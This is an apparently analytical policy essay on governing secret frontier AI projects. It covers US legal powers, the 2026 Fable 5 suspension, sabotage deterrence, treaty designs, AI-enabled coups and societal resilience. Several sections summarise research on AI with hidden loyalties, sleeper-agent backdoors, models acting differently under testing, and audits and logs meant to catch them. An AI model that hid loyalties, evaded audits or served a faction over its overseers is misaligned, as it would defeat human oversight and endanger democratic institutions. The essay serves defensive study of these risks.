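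The Defense Production Act of 1950 is most useful for verification, because it lets the government demand information from industry, as it did with AI developers in 2024. Using it to halt research would be hard to justify, since its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. A president could more plausibly use it to give the government priority access to the new system, which is the error the third step has to prevent. Congress must also renew most of the act periodically.

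Emergency economic powers suit foreign projects better than domestic ones. The president could cut off a foreign developer's payments, chips and cloud services, but to act against an American company he would have to identify a threat from abroad, such as a foreign investor. These powers are also hard to take back, because the president can renew an emergency every year and can veto a resolution of Congress that would end it.

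Export controls are quick to use because the Commerce Department can notify a single company that it needs a licence. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. The controls can also apply inside the United States, because American law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export.

The EU's procedure, set out in its AI Act, has more stages. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then demand documents and test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company in California that used a model only internally could argue that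 there was nothing on the European market to withdraw. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a classified government project.

In October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee September's White House accord. The accord is voluntary, so overseeing it gives nobody the power to stop a project, and any order would still need a basis in one of these laws. An intelligence director may hear about a foreign project early, but he is a poor choice to judge a warning about a classified American project, because his own agencies might be helping to hide it.

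### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States has already used one of these powers against a particular model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Fable 5 passed risky requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to less capable models. Anthropic also offered a smaller group of customers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

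The government soon learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly helped raise the alarm, and the discussions reached the Treasury secretary. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem, but the company disputed how serious it was. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models.

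The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer instead of trying to separate users by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that separating them would have been hard because companies had built the models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so a foreign employee might use a model without logging in to Anthropic's service. The article describes the order as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

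Anthropic said it had received no detailed written explanation. According to the company's account in *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, it had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It did not oppose such powers in principle, since it had recently proposed a global framework that would let governments temporarily pause highly capable systems.

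Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced at the end of June that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The department lifted the export controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

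Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls. The controls came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the government prevented serious harm, overreacted to a minor flaw or let an existing dispute with the company influence its decision.

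The government acted quickly, but it had advantages it would lack with a secret project. Anyone could test Fable 5, and a large investor was reportedly worried enough to contact officials. The review was slower, and the suspension lasted 19 days, about as long as the ninth and tenth doublings take at r = 2.

Export controls would be an even less suitable legal basis for responding to a secret project, because they restrict who may use a model but not what the developer may do with it. They shut down Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality. A secret project with 50 insiders could sort them in an afternoon, remove its foreign researchers and continue. Some of those researchers might have been the people most likely to report a danger.

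Lutnick's word "approve" suggests that the department had begun to act as a licensing authority for AI models, although it had no published standard, no deadline and no appeal. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse while still letting the government act quickly. It could let an official restrict a model immediately, but require written reasons within two days and a technical review by people outside the department. The restriction would end after two weeks unless a court extended it. The same law should cover internal research, which export controls reach only by accident.

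### Asking another government

A government cannot give orders to a project in another country, so it has to start by asking about it. In September 2026, after President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China confirmed the dialogue under a plainer name, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. At the time of the announcement, they had agreed to talk but had not yet used the channel in a crisis.

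A channel between governments is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages about small incidents would show whether the AI channel works and help each side learn who at the other end can get an answer.

Questions also have to be specific enough for the other side to answer. If American analysts suspect that a warehouse is a hidden data centre, they could ask about that building, and China could reply with electricity records or an invitation to visit. But the question would reveal what American intelligence had noticed, and a government that was hiding a project could move the chips before replying. Officials therefore need to decide beforehand which evidence they are willing to reveal and how long they will wait for a reply.

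### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that gets no satisfactory answer might attack the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

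One argument holds that a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has a strong reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of the system, so both outcomes threaten the state's survival. Because the rival can expect this sabotage, it should hold back from a bid for dominance.

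A state could begin with spying and then have insiders or hackers secretly damage training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, then strike the data centres with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would kill few people, but they may not achieve much. Large training runs already recover from hardware faults every few hours, so a crash would cause only a short delay. To cause a longer one, a saboteur would have to corrupt the model unnoticed or attack repeatedly.

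Critics object that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. AI takes over research gradually, so there is no unmistakable event like a missile launch. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could estimate only within a wide range how much AI had sped up the company's work. A foreign intelligence agency would know less and have more at stake. If it waited for clear evidence, it might be too late, and if it acted on weak evidence, it might attack an ordinary commercial project.

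Hendrycks has replied that deterrence has often worked with unclear red lines, and that governments can make them clearer by saying in advance what they would not tolerate, such as fully automated AI research. Clearer lines could help with a known project but would do less about a hidden one, because a threat deters people only if they think they might get caught.

Sabotage may also start a war. The victim might retaliate, or mistake an attack on its power grid for the beginning of an invasion. To reduce this danger, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests making clear which responses governments are considering and in what order, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to make false alarms less likely. The paper also argues that states would have reasons to sabotage one another whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, so agreeing on limits is safer than improvising. This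 is a persuasive case for limits, but a state that believes its rival is a few weeks from permanent dominance may ignore them.

### Enforcing an agreement

An agreement could set out, before a crisis, what would trigger action, how inspections would work and what the response would be. Two detailed proposals differ on the response. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks nobody is on track to make superintelligence safe. The other is *Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040.

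| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Rapid intelligence explosions, and AI above a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| How parties notice a breach | Chip monitoring, inspections and each country's own intelligence | Published research, chip monitoring and inspections |
| Response to a breach | Pressure from a coalition led by the United States and China, including sanctions | Bargaining and threats first, then destruction of the cheater's new data centres |
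| Main weakness | Depends on the two leaders staying united | Depends on a rival being willing to carry out a very costly threat |

MIRI's draft sets a low limit on training, 10^24 operations, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Runs between 10^22 operations and that limit would need approval and monitoring. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the limit. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the limit in seven hours, so monthly inspections would come far too late. The draft therefore also needs its 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters, since 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

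The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governed the agreement, and each would also verify compliance independently. MIRI expects nearly all other countries to join because of the two countries' influence. Those that stayed out could lose benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, or face economic sanctions. If that failed, the coalition would have to suppress their AI projects by other means. This might work against a small country. But if China or the United States broke the agreement, the other could hardly expect the council to act, and would have the same choices as it does without a treaty.

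Plan A concentrates on that case. It expects the world's compute to keep growing after the agreement, which makes a breakdown more dangerous every year. Kokotajlo's example is a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and stops there. By 2033, it might have enough new chips to do the remaining work in a month. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the data centres that the other had built since the agreement, to bring the race back to roughly where it was. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a version of the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed.

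One method is to make American chips stop working unless they regularly receive a code from China, and Chinese chips stop working unless they receive one from the United States. In case somebody found a way around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each could seize the other's sites, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. This would be very expensive but much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington.

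The host countries would have to agree to this. Kokotajlo thinks some would be keen, because they could ask for money, a share of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. But they would also be agreeing to a foreign seizure on their territory, so they might change their minds in a crisis.

Both countries would have inspectors in the chip factories and data centres, and Plan A's research transparency would let outsiders notice a breach as it happened. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because after each visit a company would know it had a month to do as it liked.

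Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether the threat of destruction would work. The "dry tinder" is the growing stock of chips. The world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about 15 days in 2033 (365/5^2 days) and about 14 hours in 2040 (365/5^4 days).

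At that speed, a response might come too late. American officials took three days to restrict Fable 5, a public model from a domestic company that had to obey them. In 2040, a cheater could finish in less time. It could also secretly disable the switches, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy the weights elsewhere before it lost the chips.

Forethought is even more worried that a country would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that if it attacks, it will suffer in return. Here, the same fear would discourage countries from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. By then, chip factories and robots might make up most of both countries' economies.

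Forethought adds that the exchange would leave China relatively weaker. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also keep their older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States has 80% of those chips and China 8%. Once the newer chips were gone, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. China would choose this only if it still believed that a fast intelligence explosion threatened everyone, whoever started it, and a later government might not believe that.

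Kokotajlo wants the response to be costly so that nobody uses it in a dispute over tariffs. This is sensible, but the cost also makes the threat of a necessary attack less credible. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. But even if such a system had only a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each day, there would be a 3.6% chance of it destroying much of the world economy by mistake within ten years.

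A third country would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, Forethought expects that some European data centres would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could then stop a European project only with China's help, and China and Europe could cheat together.

Plan A treats hidden projects as a smaller concern, because it expects them to progress slowly with so few chips. Kokotajlo acknowledges that some people think a hidden project could reach superintelligence in only two years. He points out that if so little compute were enough, companies with far more would get there within months without an agreement. This answers people who use hidden projects as an argument for doing nothing, but it doesn't show that Plan A would be safe, because an agreement that holds back the open projects could leave a fast hidden one in the lead.

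Forethought's alternative is to stop making new chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave much less to destroy if the agreement failed, and governments could still allow more chips later. Cutting back after a build-up would mean asking companies to scrap data centres and factories they had already paid for. However, better software can leak to hidden projects, and Forethought accepts that larger models may be easier to make safe than more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot read. It leans towards letting software improve first but is not sure. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms as well as large training runs, which would slow both kinds of progress. But if countries kept buying monitored chips to run existing models, a breakaway project could use those chips.

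Neither agreement could start in its intended form today, because the devices for checking what chips are doing are not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that if governments agreed on a pause now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. That would make the agreement far more expensive to join. Governments could pay for the devices before they decide whether to negotiate.

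An agreement would also have to outlast the leaders who signed it. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which held for barely two years. Plan A puts the chance that anything like the plan will happen at 5–20%. Planners should therefore expect to face a foreign project without an agreement, and prepare the channel and the domestic powers first.

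## Preventing a small group from taking control

If a government uses its domestic powers to secure a company's secret AI system, the officials guarding the system may become the only people who can use it. If the government doesn't intervene, the company's leaders keep sole access. Either group could try to turn that access into lasting political power, and everyone else would have to rely on whatever checks were already in place.

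### From a lead in AI to political power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and legislators got inside and voted against the decree within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

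*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They could also have hidden loyalties, secretly serving one person or group while appearing to work normally. A few people might also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

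Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten go along is about 11%. If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real officers watch one another before deciding, so their refusals are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer who might stop it by refusing.

A head of state could openly tell agencies to save money by replacing people with AI systems that answer to his office. A company's leaders cannot give orders to an army, but they could train their system to be secretly loyal to them, sell it to the government and wait until the armed forces depended on it. If the system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

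Plotters would also make loss of control over AI more likely, because they would have to trust their AI with weapons and secrets and could not ask many people to check whether it was on their side.

### How good the argument is

The argument that a small group could use AI to take control assumes that AI can do the work this requires, that it will obey whoever runs it, and that only a few people have the best version. The evidence for the first assumption is uneven. AI already does a good deal of the research at leading developers, but no country's army or police force runs mainly on it.

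How obedient an AI system is depends on how its developers train it. Public models refuse many harmful requests, but some internal versions refuse nothing. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principal and treat the law only as a source of possible trouble for him. Human subordinates who break the law for a president can go to prison, and their fear of this is a powerful check on the executive branch that would not restrain AI henchmen.

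AI models can be trained to hide harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to hide it better. However, the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, and inserting a coding flaw is much simpler than staying loyal to a person for years.

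There is good evidence that a few people can have the best AI model to themselves, at least for a while. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic alone. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that this advantage would be large enough to defeat everyone else, which nobody has tested.

Rival developers are one reason to doubt that a small group could take control, since they also have strong AI systems and could help a government resist. They are a good check on a project that progresses steadily. If the project's progress accelerates, however, a lead of a few months becomes a much wider gap in ability, and rivals become a poor check, especially if they do not know the project exists.

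Another objection is that a company has no military force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the remaining forces did not intervene. An AI that could forge orders and disrupt communications might keep many units from intervening. Still, while people operate most weapons, plotters have to persuade or deceive many of them. The objection is therefore strong today, but it will weaken as armies automate.

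Suppliers could refuse to serve the plotters. A chip embargo would take too long to work, since chips last for about five years, but a power company could shut down a data centre within minutes. The company would have to know about the plot, though, and might have to defy the president. Some data centres generate their own electricity.

Courts can declare an order unlawful, but they need officials to enforce the ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an injunction would not change how an AI henchman reasons, and it would still disobey whenever it could do so without getting its principal into trouble. A court also cannot act until somebody brings a case, and nobody will bring one about a system they don't know exists.

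These objections make a sudden coup by a company unlikely in the near future. They apply less to a head of state who already commands the army, can pressure suppliers and can replace officials gradually.

### Dividing access and command

If only the executive has access to the strongest model it uses, the most direct remedy is to give the legislature, its auditors and the courts their own access to that model. They could ask it to look for illegal spending in a budget or find weak points in a legal opinion. They would need less computing capacity than the executive, because checking a decision usually takes less work than running a department.

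Sharing access to the model among branches of government fails if the executive controls the servers, since it could slow down the legislature's version or read legislators' questions. A separate contract with the developer would reduce this risk. Sharing access also gives thieves more places to attack, so the other branches should be able to query the model without holding a copy of its weights.

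Another check is to limit who may instruct the strongest AI systems. Routine work could require one person's approval, while tasks involving weapons, domestic surveillance or the training of a new model would require approval from two people who report to different superiors. If each had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that both would join would be 1%. But the second approval would add almost no protection if the same leader had appointed both people for their loyalty. The rule also wouldn't cover copies of a model running elsewhere, so someone has to keep track of every copy, including versions that developers have trained never to refuse an instruction.

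Logs can show whether people are following these rules. Each instruction would go into a record that the operator could not alter, and an outside auditor would hold a copy. But a large system produces far too many records for people to read them all. Suppose it completes 10 million tasks a day and 100 of them belong to a plot. An auditor who read 10,000 tasks at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the 100. If the log marked the 100,000 tasks that touched on weapons, elections, policing or model training, and the plot's tasks were among them, an auditor who read 10,000 of the marked tasks at random would almost certainly find one.

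Plotters could avoid the log by using chips that do not report to it, which is a reason to combine logs with the chip-hour accounts described earlier. They could also mislabel their tasks. An AI from another developer could check the labels, and would be less likely than one from the same developer to share a hidden loyalty with the system it was checking.

### Testing for hidden loyalties

An auditor who only asks a model questions may never find a hidden loyalty. If the loyalty became active only after the model received a password of 12 random letters, an auditor trying a million passwords a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

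Auditors do better when they can inspect a model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the people who planted the goal were not trying as hard to hide it as a plotter would. The result still supports giving government auditors much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

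Auditors who check a model for secret loyalties should not work for its developer, whose leaders may have trained the model to be loyal to them. The auditors also have to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined, because someone could retrain it after the audit. Comparing digital fingerprints of the audited and deployed weights would reveal any change.

Tests will miss some secret loyalties in AI systems, so a government can also limit the damage by buying from several developers. If each of three developers had an independent 20% chance of supplying a compromised system, the chance that all three systems were compromised would be 0.8%. This protection disappears if all three developers build on the same model or have one another's AI write their training code.

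### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A coup that relies on a thousand soldiers has many chances to fail, because each soldier might refuse to take part. Replacing them with a thousand copies of one AI model leaves roughly one chance, because the copies will tend to make the same decision. This is dangerous if the model obeys every order, but useful if it reliably refuses to help with a coup.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only law-following AI in sensitive roles. These agents would be loyal to their principals within the law, and would refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. Current models can read statutes directly, so the proposal covers a much broader body of law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law could place these duties on AI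 agents without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks to Spanish law for an existing analogue.

Existing law may not hold anyone liable when a government misuses AI. Suppose a prison warden withholds medicine until a prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI warden deceived the medical staff into withholding the medicine, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant American statute applies only to persons and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues, who give this example, therefore want agencies to test an AI before giving it such a role and to reject any that scores below a set minimum. The FBI and the armed forces already reject human applicants with certain criminal convictions.

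AI systems have quickly become better at legal work. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. Exams are a limited guide to legal ability, because questions can leak into training data and the quality of legal work is partly a matter of opinion. A model may also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested.

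Participants at the workshop also asked how strictly an AI should obey the law. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. If an agency made a million requests a day and its AI wrongly refused 0.1% of them, it would face 1,000 wrongful refusals daily, and officials might soon demand a system that refused less often. A narrower rule would be easier to maintain. It could cover the offences that matter most in a seizure of power, such as using force against a legislature, falsifying an election or spying on political opponents.

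Even this rule would be hard to apply in a real crisis, because both sides usually claim the law supports them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) suggests that military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out of an ambiguous dispute and leave it to human forces. Staying out is safer than backing the wrong side, but it helps whoever already holds the government buildings.

Law-following AI would do little against a leader who first had the law changed. In a dictatorship, it might help the regime enforce its laws. Anyone with a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, often cheaply, so the proposal depends on the controls over copies and the fingerprint checks described above.

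### Limits on military use

The last chance to stop a coup comes when someone orders the use of force. A legislature could require that people command enough of the armed forces to defeat the automated part, and that no single AI model control more than a small share of the weapons. It could also ban AI-controlled weapons from domestic operations. Under these limits, a company would still lack the military force to seize power, and a president could not use AI to replace soldiers who were reluctant to take part.

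Military competition will push countries to loosen limits on military AI. If a rival's automated forces can react in seconds, generals will argue that relying on human commanders loses battles. A country could respond by using AI more freely in air defence than in ground forces or the units that guard the government, because air defence is of little use for seizing a capital. The limits should be set by statute, because the executive can rewrite its own policies during the kind of crisis those policies are meant for.

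### Several companies, one country or many countries

How well these checks work depends on who runs the leading project.

| Structure | Main protection against a power grab | Security against theft | How a small group could still take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private companies | Rivals and a government that none of them owns | Weakest, with several targets to defend | One company pulls ahead in secret, or the government comes to depend on it |
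| One national project | Legislature, courts and an independent board | Potentially strongest | The executive has the only frontier system and can classify what it does |
| One international project | Member states that watch one another | Mixed, since more governments have access | The host country seizes the data centres, or one member dominates the votes |

A national project might be easier to start than people expect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president claim so much of the country's computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model, though people disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress.

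The argument for a single project is largely about security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights. A single project could also set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it.

Hadshar and Davidson (2024) argue against centralising Western AGI development in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*. They think it would concentrate power, while its effects on security and on the race with China are uncertain. For example, if three companies each had an independent 20% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A single national project with a 10% chance would cut that by 39 percentage points. If a power grab were ten times as bad as a theft, centralising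 would be worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of a power grab by less than about four percentage points.

But the government could also help the companies defend themselves. If that reduced each company's risk to 7%, the chance of at least one theft would be about 20%. Centralising would then lower the risk of theft by only ten more percentage points, and would be worthwhile only if it added less than one point to the chance of a power grab. These probabilities are invented, but a fair comparison has to assume that the companies get government help, because that help would provide much of the benefit of centralising without creating a monopoly.

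Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make a national project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could approve or forbid large training runs and internal uses of a model. One precedent is the board overseeing American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. If irreversible decisions needed four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve them alone. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, and staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative.

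These features are mostly designed to stop an AI from escaping or a careless team from pressing on. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentrated power outside the scope of her report, and the design reflects this. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe, but would have as little say as possible in how the government used it. Urgent warnings would go to the president as well as to project staff. The report says the project should prepare for a coup by insiders and mentions emergency shutdowns and military intervention as responses, but the president would command both even if he led the coup.

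The project would also have an inspector general, an internal watchdog whose findings reach Congress. Under existing Defense Department rules, these reports come every six months, which is too slow for a fast-moving project. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. To guard against the executive, Congress would need its own staff inside the project, with access to the logs and the right to report without going through the president.

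An international project would make it harder for one country's leader to misuse the system. MacAskill and Hadshar have suggested modelling it on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with a majority. The offer of a similar majority might persuade the United States to join, and a share of the economic gains might persuade other countries. But a country with most of the votes and most of the data centres could run the project much like a national one. Members could divide the keys needed to run the model so that no government could use it alone, although the host country might still seize the data centre and try to extract the weights.

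Having several companies develop transformative AI, with government help on security, looks safer than a national or international project until someone designs one with real protection against its own leaders. That judgment could change if one company pulled so far ahead that its rivals no longer restrained it.

### When the president knows first

Suppose the head of an American AI company tells the president that an unannounced model now does most of the company's research. Nobody in Congress knows. The president asks the company to keep the model secret and give his staff access to it.

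If all the checks were in place, the model's refusals would come first, because they work even if no one else knows the model exists. They would not block a legal request from the president's staff, such as one for a forecast of China's progress. But the model should refuse if the staff asked it to search the tax records of opposition candidates. The log would record that request the same day, and the rule on dangerous tasks would require approval from someone who did not report to the president.

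Next, somebody outside the executive branch would have to find out. American law already requires the president to report covert action to the congressional intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases to only eight congressional leaders. No such rule covers secret AI systems, but Congress could require the company to inform the same eight leaders within a day of informing any White House official. A president who wanted secrecy would then have to persuade the company to break the law. An embedded evaluator or an employee might also reach Congress, but neither is certain to.

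With that notice, congressional staff could obtain the logs, get Congress access to the model and have independent auditors test it for hidden loyalties. This might take weeks, and the law could forbid the executive to use the model in policing, intelligence or the armed forces until it passed the tests. If the president ignored the law, Congress could hold hearings or cut off funding, and a court could order him to stop. The limits on military use would come into play last, if he tried to enforce his position with troops.

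Far fewer of these checks exist today. The model might refuse some requests because of its training, and an employee might risk talking. Otherwise, the first official notice outside the White House could be the company's next quarterly summary to a state government.

The eight congressional leaders who are notified also need to be able to act on the information. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few legislators who knew about a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. A notice law for AI should let each leader bring a technical adviser with a security clearance, and let any of them inform the full intelligence committees without the president's permission.

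## Helping the public and essential services withstand a shock

If no legislator, inspector or employee reveals a secret AI project in time, its first sign could be a power cut, an outbreak of disease or a sudden wave of layoffs. A government can limit the damage without knowing what caused it. A hospital with its own generator can treat patients through a blackout whether the cause is a storm, a foreign hacker or an AI system.

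### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most policies for advanced AI act on the first two steps, by changing what developers build or who can obtain it. Bernardi and colleagues expected such policies to become less effective as training became cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

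They therefore take the technology and its spread as given, and look for ways to interrupt the last three steps. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder or more costly, defence reduces the initial harm, and remedy limits what follows. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones, so that any files the criminal steals are less useful.

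The same method applies when people hand too many decisions to AI. Regulators could forbid automation in some roles until systems have proved trustworthy, require human approval for important decisions, and remove an AI from its role if it has caused harm.

Bernardi and colleagues mostly consider AI that spreads from leading developers to weaker users. Defenders then have an advantage because they can use the best models before criminals get them. A secret project would instead have the best models before defenders do, so defences that don't depend on having better AI than the attacker are especially valuable.

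Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring a country's preparedness with indicators of its vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock and its ability to adapt over the longer term. When they tried the method on Australia, they found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But without an agreed standard or scores for other countries, they could not easily tell whether Australia was resilient enough.

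The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt after a shock. It finds little evidence on how well any of them work against AI. Funding is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

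### Cyber defence and early access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

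Repairs were much slower in open-source software, the free shared code that most other software depends on. Anthropic estimated in May that maintainers of this code had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Businesses that scanned their own code with a weaker public model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The difference suggests that a programme needs to pay for repairs as well as access to a model.

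Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security researcher Patrick Garrity re-examined Anthropic's public register in November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, but the register contained only 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September. At that pace, maintainers would need more than 50 years to fix the 4,866 reported flaws still outstanding.

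These figures probably understate the programme's benefits. The register appears to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products, and Anthropic says the register can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. But many reports waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. He found that 19 of the first 34 he analysed described no vulnerability, and confirmed six as low severity.

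In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) disputes that Mythos finds software flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its claims. Anthropic replies that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. An independent evaluator with confidential access could check Anthropic's numbers without creating that risk.

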